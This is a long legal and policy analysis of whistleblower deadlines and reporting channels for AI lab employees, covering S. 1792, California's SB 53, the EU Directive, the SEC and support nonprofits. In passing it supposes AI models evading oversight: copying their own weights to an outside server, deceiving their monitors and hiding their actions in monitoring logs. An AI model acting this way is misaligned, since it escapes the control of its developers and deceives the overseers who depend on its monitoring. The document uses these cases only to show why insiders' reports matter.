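Under S. 1792, a reporter must first complain to the Labor Department and may go to court only if the department has issued no final decision after 180 days. The bill itself sets no time limit for that first complaint, but it applies the "rules and procedures" of an aviation whistleblower law known as AIR21, and those rules include a 90-day limit. Legal 500 describes the bill as giving people six years to bring a claim, but that period applies only to the court stage.

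A reporter who files on day 91 could therefore lose both routes, because the Labor Department could reject her complaint as late, and without a valid complaint she could not go to court, even though the six years had barely begun. She could argue, though not strongly, that Congress would not have written a six-year limit for people who had only 90 days to take the first step. Even with the 90-day deadline, the six-year limit has some use for people who complain to the department in time and then wait years for a decision.

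The Federal Railroad Safety Act also borrows the aviation procedure but gives workers 180 days to file (OSHA, 2015). The Anti-Money Laundering Act is closer to S. 1792, with the same doubled back pay and 180-day wait before a case can go to court. OSHA, which issued a rule on how complaints under that act proceed (OSHA, 2025), gives people 90 days to file them and would probably apply the same limit to S. 1792. The defence-bill amendment, which Sayidali and colleagues call nearly identical, probably has the same problem. Adding a sentence that gives people at least 180 days to file would solve it.

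The court limit is also ambiguous. The bill bars a suit more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the reporter knew or should have known the key facts. Read literally, either bar alone blocks the suit. A researcher who knows on the day she is dismissed that her employer is retaliating would then have three years to sue rather than six. But then the bill's ten-year maximum would never apply, because the six-year bar would always come first. The drafters may have meant the three years to help people who discover the retaliation late. A careful lawyer would still file by the earliest date.

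A reporter who files on time can still miss a later deadline. Under the aviation procedure, each side has 30 days to object to OSHA's findings (OSHA, 2002). If nobody objects, the findings become final. Under section 11(c), the worker has 15 days to request a review.

### When time starts

For most federal claims, the filing period starts when the employer tells the worker about its decision, even if the decision takes effect much later. The Supreme Court set this rule in *Delaware State College v. Ricks* (1980). The college had refused tenure to Columbus Ricks, a professor, and told him in June 1974 that his last contract would end in June 1975. He filed a discrimination complaint in April 1975, while he was still teaching there. The Court held that the 180-day filing period had started when the college told him of its decision in June 1974, so his complaint was months late.

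OSHA applies the same rule. Its regulation on aviation complaints (eCFR) counts the 90 days from when the employer has "both made and communicated" its decision. The notice has to be definite. A letter giving a termination date would start the 90 days, but a manager's remark that someone's future looks uncertain normally would not.

Retaliation involving equity can take effect long after the person is told about it. Suppose a lab tells a former researcher in January that it will exclude her from a share sale in September because she spoke to a regulator. She loses no money until September, but under *Ricks* her time to file a complaint probably starts in January. If the limit is 90 or 180 days, the deadline would pass before the sale.

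Each separate act of retaliation normally has its own deadline, as the Supreme Court held in *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002). If a lab removes a reporter from her project in February and dismisses her in November, a complaint in December may be in time for the dismissal but too late for the removal. She can usually still cite the removal as evidence.

Other jurisdictions count the deadline from a later date. The California Supreme Court declined to follow *Ricks* in *Romano v. Rockwell International* (1996), which concerned several kinds of claim over a dismissal, and counted time from the day the job ended. A British worker serving out her notice has until some months after her last day to claim unfair dismissal. The later date makes sense for someone who has not yet lost anything and may hope her employer will change its mind. The argument for *Ricks* is that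 a worker who knows of the decision can already challenge it, and that an early challenge gives the employer a chance to reverse it.

### Why waiting for an internal inquiry can forfeit a claim

Courts may suspend a deadline if the employer hid the decision or misled the worker about the reason for it, or if she filed the right complaint on time but with the wrong agency. They may also suspend it for a serious illness, but usually not because the worker didn't know the deadline. In *Ricks*, the Court refused to suspend the deadline while the college considered the professor's internal grievance, so a company's own inquiry into retaliation does not normally suspend it either.

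A deadline that keeps running during an internal complaint penalises employees who complain internally first, as most reporting policies ask them to. Suppose a lab tells an engineer on 1 March that her job will end on 30 April. She believes this is retaliation for a safety report and complains internally, and on 15 June the lab replies that it found no retaliation. By then, a 30-day deadline counted from 1 March would have passed on 31 March, and a 90-day deadline on 30 May. If Sarbanes-Oxley covered her report, its 180-day deadline would give her until 28 August. The three-month British limit starts on her last day, so she would have until 29 July even without a pause for conciliation.

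Delays of this length are common. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) analyses 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines and has an interest in showing that they work, but its figures on retaliation are not flattering. The median organisation took 35 days to close a retaliation case, longer than the 30-day limit under section 11(c). Organisations substantiated only 16 per cent of the retaliation complaints they decided. They were judging themselves, so the figure doesn't show how many complaints were true. But someone who lets a deadline pass while she waits for an internal inquiry loses a legal claim, and the inquiry will probably go against her.

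OpenAI's follow-up after a retaliation investigation is a useful check for anyone still at the company, but it comes too late to remind them of a short deadline.

A reporter can protect herself by asking the company to agree in writing that the time limit pauses during its inquiry. If the company refuses, she can file while the inquiry continues. OSHA accepts complaints online, by telephone and in person, so filing can take less than a day. But she can't file anonymously, and OSHA will notify her employer if it investigates. An anonymous reporter whose manager has guessed her identity may reasonably hope that the suspicion will pass, but she must either confirm it by filing before the deadline or give up her claim.

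A legislature could remove most of this difficulty by suspending the deadline while a company investigates, up to a fixed maximum. Companies would then have a reason to finish promptly, and reporters would not have to start a legal dispute to keep their rights.

### Rules that reward prompt reports and still accept late ones

American aviation has a time limit that costs a late reporter a benefit without shutting out the report. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates civil aviation. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others have used it since 1976 to report errors and hazards in confidence. It works as follows:

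1. A pilot strays from her assigned altitude by mistake and sends NASA a report.
2. NASA removes the details that identify her and returns a dated slip as proof that she reported.
3. If the FAA later finds the violation by other means, it can still put the violation on her record.
4. It will not fine her or suspend her licence if she shows that she reported within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when she became aware of it or should have.

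The violation must also have been inadvertent, and it must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. A pilot who reports on day 11 loses the relief, but NASA still accepts her report and can use it to warn others.

The ten days can start when the pilot becomes aware of the violation, so a pilot who discovers a mistake late can still meet the deadline. How much the deadline speeds up reports is hard to measure, because pilots have other reasons to report and some probably do so mainly to protect themselves. Their reports still contain information about what went wrong.

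An AI lab could similarly promise not to discipline an engineer who mistakenly runs a model without its monitor, as long as she reports it within ten days. That would give her a reason to report an error she might otherwise hide. The promise would do much less for an employee who wants to report her manager, because the employee has done nothing that needs to be excused. She needs protection from retaliation, and a deadline on that protection would hurt her.

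The SEC pays awards to people whose information leads to successful enforcement, and the information usually has to be new to the agency. An employee who first reports inside her company therefore risks losing the award to a colleague who goes directly to the SEC. But if she gives the SEC the same information within 120 days of her internal report, the agency treats her as having reported to it on the earlier date.

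Suppose a researcher tells her lab's compliance team on 1 March that executives have misled investors about a safety test, and a colleague tips off the SEC on 1 May. The researcher still counts as having reported first if she files with the SEC by 29 June. If she files later, the SEC will still accept her information but will date her report from the day she filed, which puts it after her colleague's.

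The SEC's 120-day rule lets employees try the internal channel with little to lose, and gives them a date by which to go outside if it fails. The rule affects only awards. The 180-day deadline under Sarbanes-Oxley keeps running, and employees have no retaliation claim under Dodd-Frank until they report to the SEC. Under a separate SEC rule, compliance officers, internal auditors and some others ordinarily can't claim awards for what they learn in their jobs, but one of the exceptions lets them do so once 120 days have passed since they reported it internally.

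The SEC may also reduce an award if the person delayed unreasonably, so it can treat someone who waited for a larger fraud to develop differently from someone who delayed out of fear. Its strictest deadline is the 90 days people have to apply for an award after it announces a qualifying case. Late applicants can lose the entire award, even if their information made the case possible.

### An illustration of what a cutoff would cost

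A simple model shows what would happen if a law excluded reports made after a deadline or left them unprotected. Its numbers are illustrative assumptions.

Suppose people wait an average of 60 days between a dangerous event and their report, and the delays follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that someone reports tomorrow is the same however long she has already waited. A cutoff of D days then excludes a share of reports equal to exp(−D/60). Some people would respond to a cutoff by reporting sooner. If half of those who would have been late report on the last permitted day instead, the excluded share halves.

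| Cutoff | Reports lost if nobody hurries | Reports lost if half of the late reporters hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 61% | 30% |
| 60 days | 37% | 18% |
| 90 days | 22% | 11% |
| 180 days | 5% | 2% |
| 365 days | 0.2% | 0.1% |

The benefit is that the hurried reports arrive earlier. In this model, someone who has not reported by the cutoff would on average have waited another 60 days. With a 30-day cutoff and 100 potential reports, about 30 arrive 60 days sooner and about 30 never arrive, so one report is lost for each one hurried. A 180-day cutoff hurries and loses far fewer reports, but the ratio is the same. Changing the length of the cutoff therefore changes how many reports are affected without improving the tradeoff.

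Whether the cutoff is worthwhile depends on how quickly a report loses value. If h is the share of late reporters who hurry to meet it, the cutoff avoids 60h/(1−h) days of delay for each report lost. When half hurry, it is worthwhile only if a report loses more than a sixtieth of its value, or about 1.7 per cent, with each day of delay. A warning that a model is about to copy its weights to an outside server could easily lose value that fast, but a report that a lab misled the public about last year's tests would not.

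A cutoff counted from the event works less well when people discover the danger late. Suppose a third of the people who would miss the 30-day cutoff don't learn of the danger until after it has passed, so they can't report in time. If half of the others report earlier to meet the cutoff, about 20 reports arrive sooner and 40 are lost. The cutoff is then worthwhile only if each day of delay removes more than 3.3 per cent of a report's value. Counting the time from discovery, as the aviation system allows, avoids the loss caused by late discovery.

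Fear has a larger effect. A deadline gives a frightened employee less time to find a lawyer, look for another job or persuade a colleague to report with her, without removing the reason for her fear. If only a tenth of those who would have reported late hurry to meet the deadline, it excludes nine reports for each one it speeds up. A day's delay would then have to reduce a report's value by 15 per cent to justify the deadline. The excluded reports may also be more valuable than average, since people have most reason to fear reporting serious misconduct by powerful colleagues.

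The model leaves out some possible benefits of a deadline, which might speed up people who would have reported in time anyway, or prompt someone who would otherwise have put off the decision indefinitely. But a deadline might equally lead a person who would have reported on day 5 to wait until day 29.

### How long people wait in practice

NAVEX's data suggest that an average delay of 60 days is too long for ordinary workplace reports. At the median organisation in 2025, the typical gap between an incident and its report was 8 days, while the average was 24 days, raised by a few very late reports. An exponential distribution with an average of 24 days fits these data badly, because its typical delay would be about 17 days. A lognormal distribution can match both figures because it allows for many quick reports and a few extremely late ones. The next table compares the three assumptions when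 nobody hurries to meet a deadline.

| Cutoff | Exponential, average 60 days | Exponential, average 24 days | Lognormal, median 8 and average 24 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 61% | 29% | 19% |
| 90 days | 22% | 2% | 5% |
| 180 days | 5% | Less than 0.1% | 2% |

On the third assumption, a 30-day cutoff would still exclude nearly one report in five. The people excluded would otherwise have waited about 63 more days on average, almost the same as in the first model, so the earlier calculation of when a 30-day cutoff is worthwhile still roughly holds. A 180-day cutoff would exclude far fewer reports, but more than in the exponential version with the same average.

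These figures are only a rough guide to AI labs. NAVEX takes a median across organisations, which doesn't describe any single group of reporters. Its data also leave out people who never reported. More than half of the reports at a typical organisation concern workplace conduct, such as incivility or discrimination, which the victim usually notices at once.

Reports about environment, health and safety typically arrived 5 days after the event, while those about accounting and auditing took 15 days. At one organisation in ten, the typical accounting report took 151 days or more. Accounting fraud resembles some of the worst problems at a lab, because the people responsible may hide it and an employee may need several documents to recognise it. A physical hazard is easier to see. If AI reports follow the same pattern, people will report obvious dangers quickly without a deadline, and a cutoff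 will mostly exclude reports of problems that someone has concealed.

Fear may lengthen delays too. In a press release on its 2024 data, carried by Mondaq, NAVEX reports a median reporting delay of 13 days in Europe, 12 in the Asia-Pacific region and 8 in North America. NAVEX suggests that people who delay may fear retaliation or not know where to report. Europe and the Asia-Pacific region also had some of the highest rates of anonymous reporting, which is consistent with fear, but differences in the kinds of report could explain both the longer delays and the anonymity.

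At the median organisation, 55 per cent of reports were anonymous in 2025, and investigators substantiated 44 per cent of the allegations they decided. They substantiated 34 per cent of anonymous reports and 50 per cent of named ones. Only 31 per cent of anonymous reporters came back to the system after filing. A deadline that pushed frightened people to report before they were ready to give their names could produce more anonymous reports, which investigators substantiate less often. The most useful evidence on cutoffs would be substantiation rates by length of delay. If reports made after six months were substantiated about as often as those made within a week, there would be little reason to exclude them.

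### The case for cutoffs

The main argument for a cutoff is that evidence deteriorates. People forget what they said in a meeting, and a lab may delete test logs or replace the model version that somebody complained about. NAVEX also points out that memories fade. An early report lets an investigator reproduce a result that may be impossible to reproduce a year later.

Another argument for deadlines is fairness to the accused. A manager who approved a release four years ago may no longer have the messages that would explain why, and may have left the company that held them. Without a deadline, a reporter could also hold back an accusation until she expected a bad performance review. Companies want a date after which a dismissal can no longer lead to a lawsuit, so that they can fill the job and close their accounts.

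These are good reasons to set a deadline for retaliation claims, which ask a court to make one party compensate another for a past act. They don't justify a deadline as short as 30 days. Few logs or memories disappear in a month, and a dismissed employee may spend most of it looking for work and a lawyer. When California doubled its deadline to a year, the California Workplace Law Blog said claims under section 1102.5 might increase, but an increase would not show that the added claims were weak. A deadline of at least a year, starting when the worker knows of the decision and has reason to suspect retaliation, would leave most of the evidence intact.

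The arguments for deadlines are much weaker when someone is reporting a danger. A regulator that receives a warning about something seen two years ago can check whether the model is still in use and still has the fault, without having to punish anyone. It can also give less weight to claims that nobody can now verify. A danger can also outlast any deadline. If a lab's model still has a hidden flaw, excluding a report because the reporter first saw the flaw last year would keep the regulator from learning about a current risk.

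## Government bodies and nonprofits that receive reports

A report to an outside body can lead to action only if that body has the power to act and staff who understand the problem. The reporter may never learn the result, because several of the main recipients have no duty to tell her.

### California's Attorney General

Covered employees who want to report a catastrophic risk outside the company can use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline, which serves every industry. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, a call goes through these steps:

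1. The caller describes a possible violation of state or federal law, or a company's breach of its duties to shareholders, investors or employees.
2. The office reviews the call. During this initial review, it must keep her identity and her information in confidence.
3. The office refers the call to "the appropriate government authority".
4. That authority decides whether to investigate.

Neither the hotline law nor SB 53 requires anyone to acknowledge the report or tell the caller what happened. The AI Whistleblower Initiative argues that this kind of silence may drive people to go public. One legal safeguard for calling early is that a call alone can't start a limitation period, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

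The confidentiality duty in the second step covers hotline calls only during the initial review. LawAI's objection that reports to the Attorney General carry no requirement of anonymity or confidentiality is therefore a little too strong for those calls. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but the Attorney General may share them with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. Before doing so, the office must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. The list omits the risk to the reporter, although the law forbids the office to compromise her confidentiality in its annual summaries. A reporter who fears exposure should therefore leave identifying details out of her first account where she can.

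Only the California Attorney General can sue for civil penalties under SB 53, and the office can also investigate. In August 2026 it announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and in late September it served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

### California's Office of Emergency Services

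Companies send their incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services, which also takes reports of critical safety incidents from the public. When Gray and Noveroske, of the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, wrote about the Office, it had not yet released its official reporting system and was giving out contact details as a stopgap. The Office can pass reports to the same bodies as the Attorney General can, but LawAI finds that it has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The Office is not required to reply to members of the public who send reports.

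An employee could easily use the California Office of Emergency Services' public form by mistake. SB 53 protects covered employees who report a catastrophic risk to certain recipients, but the Office isn't one of them. Because it is a government agency, Labor Code section 1102.5 should protect an employee who reports a violation of law there, but she may have no protection if the danger she reports breaks no law. SB 53 would have protected the same report to the Attorney General.

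The Office has some information it can check reports against. Large frontier developers must send it, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, believe the Office can specify the details of these assessments and so force labs to find and report more risks themselves. The statute offers little support for this view. It tells the Office to set up a way to submit the summaries, but leaves the assessments and even the schedule largely to the companies.

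The Office houses the state's Cybersecurity Integration Center, so it has staff who understand network intrusions, but judging whether a model deceived its monitors takes a different skill.

### New York's call for AI insiders

On 17 September 2026, New York Attorney General Letitia James urged workers who know of "dangerous" or potentially unlawful conduct in AI development to report it to the state, according to Gurrieri's *NY AG Seeks Tips From Workers On AI Firms' Unsafe Activity* (2026). Workers submit reports through a secure portal that her office opened in 2019. FindKnowDo's *N.Y. AG Launches Online "Whistleblower Portal"* explains that, at launch, anonymous reporters had to download Tor, a browser that hides the user's location, and use it to upload their complaints and files. They then used a unique code to exchange messages with the office. Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower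 submission system* (2019) confirms that they could do this without revealing their identities.

The office asked for information about danger, but its powers depend mostly on whether someone has broken the law. According to a law-firm alert on Mondaq, it may use the RAISE Act (from January 2027), New York's SHIELD Act on data security, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and its general civil authority. No statute appears to set a deadline for the office to respond to people who submit reports.

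Two months after the call, James announced an AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency Unit. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for investigations across the Attorney General's office, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). In late November, the office was still looking for attorneys to staff the unit (The Legal 500, *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States*, 2026). Separately, a new centre at Binghamton University will evaluate advanced AI systems and help the state's AI office review companies' safety frameworks, with $55 million in backing according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The centre works with the AI office, which receives companies' incident reports, so its experts will not automatically see what insiders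 tell the Attorney General.

SB 53 protects reports of catastrophic risk made to "the Attorney General", which almost certainly means California's. If a safety researcher in San Francisco answers New York's call and reports there instead, she may lose protection unless her report alleges a violation or New York law governs her job.

### The EU's handling deadlines and its AI Office

The EU's Whistleblowing Directive sets deadlines for both internal and external recipients, in Articles 9 and 11.

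| Duty | Internal channel | External channel |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge the report | Within 7 days | Within 7 days, unless the reporter asks for no acknowledgement or it could expose her identity |
| Give feedback | Within 3 months of the acknowledgement, or of the end of the 7 days if the company sent none | Within 3 months, or 6 months in duly justified cases |
| Report the final outcome | No separate duty | Yes, under procedures in national law, with no fixed deadline |
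| Deal with a report sent to the wrong authority | No rule | Pass it to the right authority within a reasonable time and tell the reporter without delay |

Under the Directive, feedback means telling the reporter what action the recipient has taken or plans to take, and why, even if the investigation is still going on. If an engineer reports to her company on 1 March and it acknowledges the report on 8 March, it must give her feedback by 8 June. It could do this by telling her that it has hired an outside expert to repeat a test, and why. National authorities may close a clearly minor case without following it up, but they must give the reporter their reasons.

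The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act in any official EU language, anonymously if they wish, and then read updates and answer questions through a secure inbox. The Directive's deadlines apply to the authorities of member states, so they don't clearly apply to the AI Office. But people who report to EU bodies qualify for the Directive's protection under the same conditions as people who report to national authorities.

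The AI Office has the strongest powers of any recipient described here. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, fine the provider, and restrict or withdraw a model from the EU market. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can also ask the provider for safeguards when its evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. The Office employs technical specialists, and a scientific panel of independent experts can alert it to systemic risks.

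Ganz and Koch suggest that American insiders might take their concerns to Europe if no expert body exists at home. The AI Office might well understand a report from California better than a state agency would. But SB 53 doesn't protect reports to the AI Office, section 1102.5 covers breaches of American law rather than EU law, and the Directive works through the national laws of EU countries. A Californian employee who loses her job over such a report may therefore have no legal claim anywhere.

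### The SEC, when a lab has misled investors

The Securities and Exchange Commission takes tips through an online form or by post. It can subpoena records, sue for fraud and refer cases to criminal prosecutors. If a whistleblower's information leads to more than $1 million in penalties, she receives between 10 and 30 per cent of what the government collects. She can stay anonymous and still claim an award if a lawyer files for her. By law, the agency must generally keep from the public any information that could identify her. It also keeps its investigations confidential, so she may wait years without learning whether it opened one.

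The SEC can act against a lab that isn't listed on a stock exchange, because the ban on fraud also covers private sales of shares. In April 2025 the agency sued the founder of Nate, a private start-up, alleging that he had told investors its shopping app ran on AI when contract workers were completing most purchases by hand. Since early 2025 the SEC has had a unit of about 30 lawyers and fraud specialists for cyber and emerging technologies, including AI, though they know more about fraud than about model safety.

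The SEC is a suitable place to report that executives told investors a model had passed a safety test it had failed. It is poorly suited to reports that a model is dangerous, because a lab that described the danger honestly to its investors has not deceived them, even if the model could hurt many people.

### Dangers that break no law

LawAI's main objection to California's SB 53 is that it lets covered employees report a catastrophic risk without making clear who should act on the report. The Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless a law has been broken, the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to compel anything, and no federal authority has established jurisdiction over such risks. SB 53 also doesn't define "federal authority", and LawAI warns that the term may not include members of Congress.

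Suppose a covered employee finds that a model would help a novice make a nerve agent. Her lab's published framework sets no limit on this capability, so releasing the model wouldn't breach it, and nobody has made a false statement. She can still lawfully report the danger to the Attorney General. The office could alert the Governor or a federal agency, or ask the company what it intends to do. The company might delay the release if it knows the state is aware of the danger, but SB 53 doesn't let the office order a delay.

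General law may give the office more power to act than the objection implies. States responding to intrusions by AI agents have generally relied on broad consumer protection laws, according to The Legal 500. California's Unfair Competition Law forbids "unfair" business practices as well as unlawful ones, and courts can issue injunctions under it. On 15 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to the California Department of Justice's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). If the suit succeeds, the lack of an AI-specific violation will matter less. But the state filed it four months after the Hugging Face attack, when there was a public record of what had gone wrong. It would be much harder to build a case from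 an employee's warning about a model that hasn't yet harmed anyone.

CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies in September 2026 to recommend how to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) summarises the resulting recommendations, which include authority to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency. This proposed power is not yet law, but it would answer most of LawAI's objection if officials could use it before harm occurred.

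### California's efforts to gain expertise

A government body's powers are of little use if its officials can't understand the reports they receive. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative in which every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. Ganz and Koch don't give the number of respondents, and people who answer such a survey may be unusually worried, so the unanimous result is weaker evidence than it appears. Still, employees who lack confidence in the government's response have little reason to risk their careers by reporting.

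A California bill that would have required the Attorney General to build a dedicated AI team stalled in committee in August 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 69*. The Attorney General went ahead without it. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) reported in November 2025 that he planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists". By February 2026 he was describing an "AI oversight, accountability and regulation program", in an interview carried by The Star's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). Because the office created the program itself, a later Attorney General could shrink it more easily than one required by statute.

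The state is also arranging to use outside expertise. Newsom's order told agencies to speed up work on two recently signed laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. An agency that receives a technical report could in principle ask an independent assessor for help, though it would first have to check that the assessor doesn't depend on the lab in question for its income.

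### How many reports have arrived

No government body appears to have published a count of reports from AI insiders. California's first figures are due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services begins yearly summaries of incidents and the Attorney General must start producing similar summaries of reports from covered employees.

The summaries from the Office of Emergency Services and the Attorney General need to cover only the reports each office has reviewed. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to review reports from the public, so its summary could omit many of them. The Attorney General's figures don't have to include reports of legal violations from employees outside the covered class. A low number could mean that few people reported, that the office reviewed few of the reports it received, or that insiders reported elsewhere. The SEC's annual report for 2024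 sorted tips into categories that included cryptocurrency but not AI, so its figures don't show how many tips concerned AI.

### Nonprofits that help reporters

People often need help before they are ready to report to an agency. They may not know whether what they saw is dangerous, whether the law protects them, or whether a colleague shares their concern. Four nonprofits offer different kinds of help.

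The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) focuses on people at frontier labs. Its Contact Hub connects them with pro bono lawyers and support organisations, and it offers grants towards legal defence. Through its Third Opinion service, insiders can anonymously question an independent technical expert, whom they choose together with AIWI, without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask whether a certain pattern in a monitoring log usually means that a model is hiding its actions, without naming the model or sharing the log. The expert's answer is limited by her description, but it might help her decide whether to make a report.

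Whistleblower Aid provides legal representation. It represented Frances Haugen, who took Facebook's internal documents to the SEC, Congress and the press in 2021. People can first contact it through SecureDrop, software for sending messages and files anonymously, while it decides whether it can help. Whistleblower Aid's *SecureDrop* warns that the system won't protect someone who is already under surveillance or whose computer is compromised, which gives lab employees a strong reason never to use a work laptop to contact it.

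The Signals Network gives whistleblowers legal, psychological and security help after a disclosure, and advises them on dealing with the media. Psst, a nonprofit for tech workers, runs an encrypted online "safe" where they can deposit concerns. Psst can hold one person's account until someone else deposits a matching one, and its lawyers can then help them come forward together. This is a form of information escrow, in which a third party withholds a report until an agreed condition is met.

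Matching reduces the fear of being the only accuser, and two independent accounts are more convincing than one. It works better when more people know about the problem. Suppose each person who knows has a 10 per cent chance of depositing a concern, independently of the others. The chance that someone who deposits will be joined by at least one other person is about 99 per cent if 50 people know, but 34 per cent if only 5 do. Labs restrict their most sensitive test results to small groups, so the worst dangers may be the least likely to produce a match. Waiting for a match would also be a poor choice if the model is due for release next week.

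### Telling a lawyer, a regulator, a nonprofit or a journalist

The same facts carry different legal protection depending on who hears them. The table describes the position of an employee in California.

| Listener | Secrecy of what she says | Immunity under federal trade secret law | Protection from retaliation under SB 53 or section 1102.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own lawyer | Attorney-client privilege generally keeps it secret, even if she never hires the lawyer | Yes, if she speaks in confidence solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | Neither law lists a private lawyer as a recipient |
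| A regulator | Depends on the agency's rules, and it may share the report with other agencies | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, if she meets the law's tests for the person, subject and belief |
| A nonprofit | A promise of confidentiality, which a court can usually override | No, unless she is speaking to its lawyers for legal advice on a suspected violation | No |
| A journalist | California's shield law lets a journalist refuse to name her, but doesn't stop the company from finding her another way | No | No |

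Attorney-client privilege protects what a whistleblower tells her lawyer, who must be her own and not the company's. It doesn't protect the underlying facts or the company's documents. If she copies an evaluation log and gives it to her lawyer, the company may still claim that she broke her confidentiality agreement, so she should ask the lawyer what she may safely show him before she copies anything.

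Some nonprofits act as lawyers for whistleblowers and others don't. A conversation with a lawyer at Whistleblower Aid about possible representation should be privileged, but a message to an adviser who only makes introductions may not be, even if the adviser is careful. Third Opinion's limit on confidential information therefore helps the person asking, because an expert can't be forced to hand over something they never received.

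Going to a journalist carries the most legal risk in California. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't expressly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. The EU Directive protects such disclosure in some circumstances, including when someone reasonably believes a breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest.

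## When the same matter is open in several channels

An engineer who has told her company's compliance team about a dangerous model can usually tell a regulator too, and a colleague may already have told somebody else. When the same matter is open in several channels at once, they are called parallel channels. Lawmakers and companies can choose from six main rules for handling such cases, and a report can get lost in a different way under each.

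| Rule | What it prevents | How it can bury a report |
|---|---|---|
| Free choice of channel | Dependence on a recipient the reporter distrusts | Each recipient assumes that another is dealing with it |
| Internal report first | Outside inquiries into problems the company could fix in a day | The people responsible hear of it first and can stall |
| Refusal of a matter pending elsewhere | Duplicate work and conflicting findings | The earlier inquiry may be narrower or weaker |
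| Suspension until another inquiry ends | Conflicting findings, and interviews that spoil later ones | The other inquiry drags on while evidence disappears |
| Transfer to another recipient | A case stuck with somebody who can't act on it | The report gets lost, or loses its confidentiality on the way |
| Joint handling | Repeated interviews, and one inquiry damaging another's evidence | The company steers the shared inquiry, or more people learn who reported |

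Duplicate work burdens a state office with few AI experts. Conflicting findings do less harm than they seem to, because if a company concludes that its model behaved safely and an outside evaluator concludes that it deceived its monitors, a regulator can see where to look. The best reason to coordinate is to avoid spoiling evidence. An early interview can warn a manager to delete messages, and staff who have gone over an event with company lawyers may give the next investigator a rehearsed account. But investigators can copy computer logs without damaging the originals, so a rule can delay interviews and still let everyone secure the logs immediately.

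### Whether the company must hear first

The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), requires member states to encourage internal reporting first, but only where the company can deal with the breach effectively and the reporter judges that there is no risk of retaliation. Article 10 lets the reporter go straight to a national authority without explaining why she bypassed the company.

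California gives covered employees the same choice, and SB 53 probably bars frontier developers from requiring them to report internally first. According to the text on FindLaw, a developer may not adopt or enforce a policy that prevents a covered employee from disclosing a qualifying danger to the Attorney General. A policy that made an employee wait for an internal review would prevent the disclosure until the review ended. The company could reply that it had only delayed the report, but if the model went on sale in the meantime, the delay would have defeated the report's purpose.

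OpenAI strongly encourages staff to report internally, but tells them they can always go to an outside authority without notifying the company first. It names the California Attorney General's hotline as one place to report "potentially catastrophic safety issues".

The main argument for requiring an internal report first is speed, but this rule would also cover concerns about executives' own decisions, where telling the company first helps little. The Directive's approach keeps most of the benefit, because people who trust their company will usually tell it first anyway.

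American securities law can disadvantage an employee who reports to her company first. Dodd-Frank defines a whistleblower as someone who gives the SEC information about a securities violation. One clause of its anti-retaliation rule also covers disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley protects, including internal ones, and the SEC had read that clause as protecting people who reported only inside their companies. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers*, which concerned a property company vice-president who had told only his senior managers, the Supreme Court unanimously held that a person must meet the definition to be protected by any of the rule's clauses.

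The order of events therefore matters. An employee who tells both her manager and the SEC has Dodd-Frank protection even if the company punishes her only for what she told the manager. If she tells her manager on Monday, loses her job on Wednesday and writes to the SEC on Friday, she has no Dodd-Frank protection, because she was not yet a whistleblower when the company dismissed her. The Court thought Congress wanted to draw reports to the SEC, and the rule probably does so. But it also gives a careful employee a reason to open a second channel before she knows whether the first one works. The SEC's 120-day rule weakens that reason for awards but not for protection against retaliation.

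The U.S. Senate bill on AI whistleblowers, S. 1792, would avoid the problem by protecting employees who report only to a supervisor or to a colleague with authority to investigate.

### Going public when nobody acts

Article 15 of the Directive protects a reporter who goes public if she has already reported to an authority and nobody has taken appropriate action within the time allowed for feedback. She need not have reported internally first.

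Suppose an engineer in France reports to her company on 1 March. The company acknowledges the report on 8 March and has done nothing by 8 June, when its three months end. She writes to the national authority on 9 June. If the authority does nothing either, she can go public from about 9 September, or from about 9 December if it can justify taking six months. If she had gone directly to the authority on 1 March and it had done nothing within three months, she could have gone public from about 1 June, more than three months earlier than by trying the company first.

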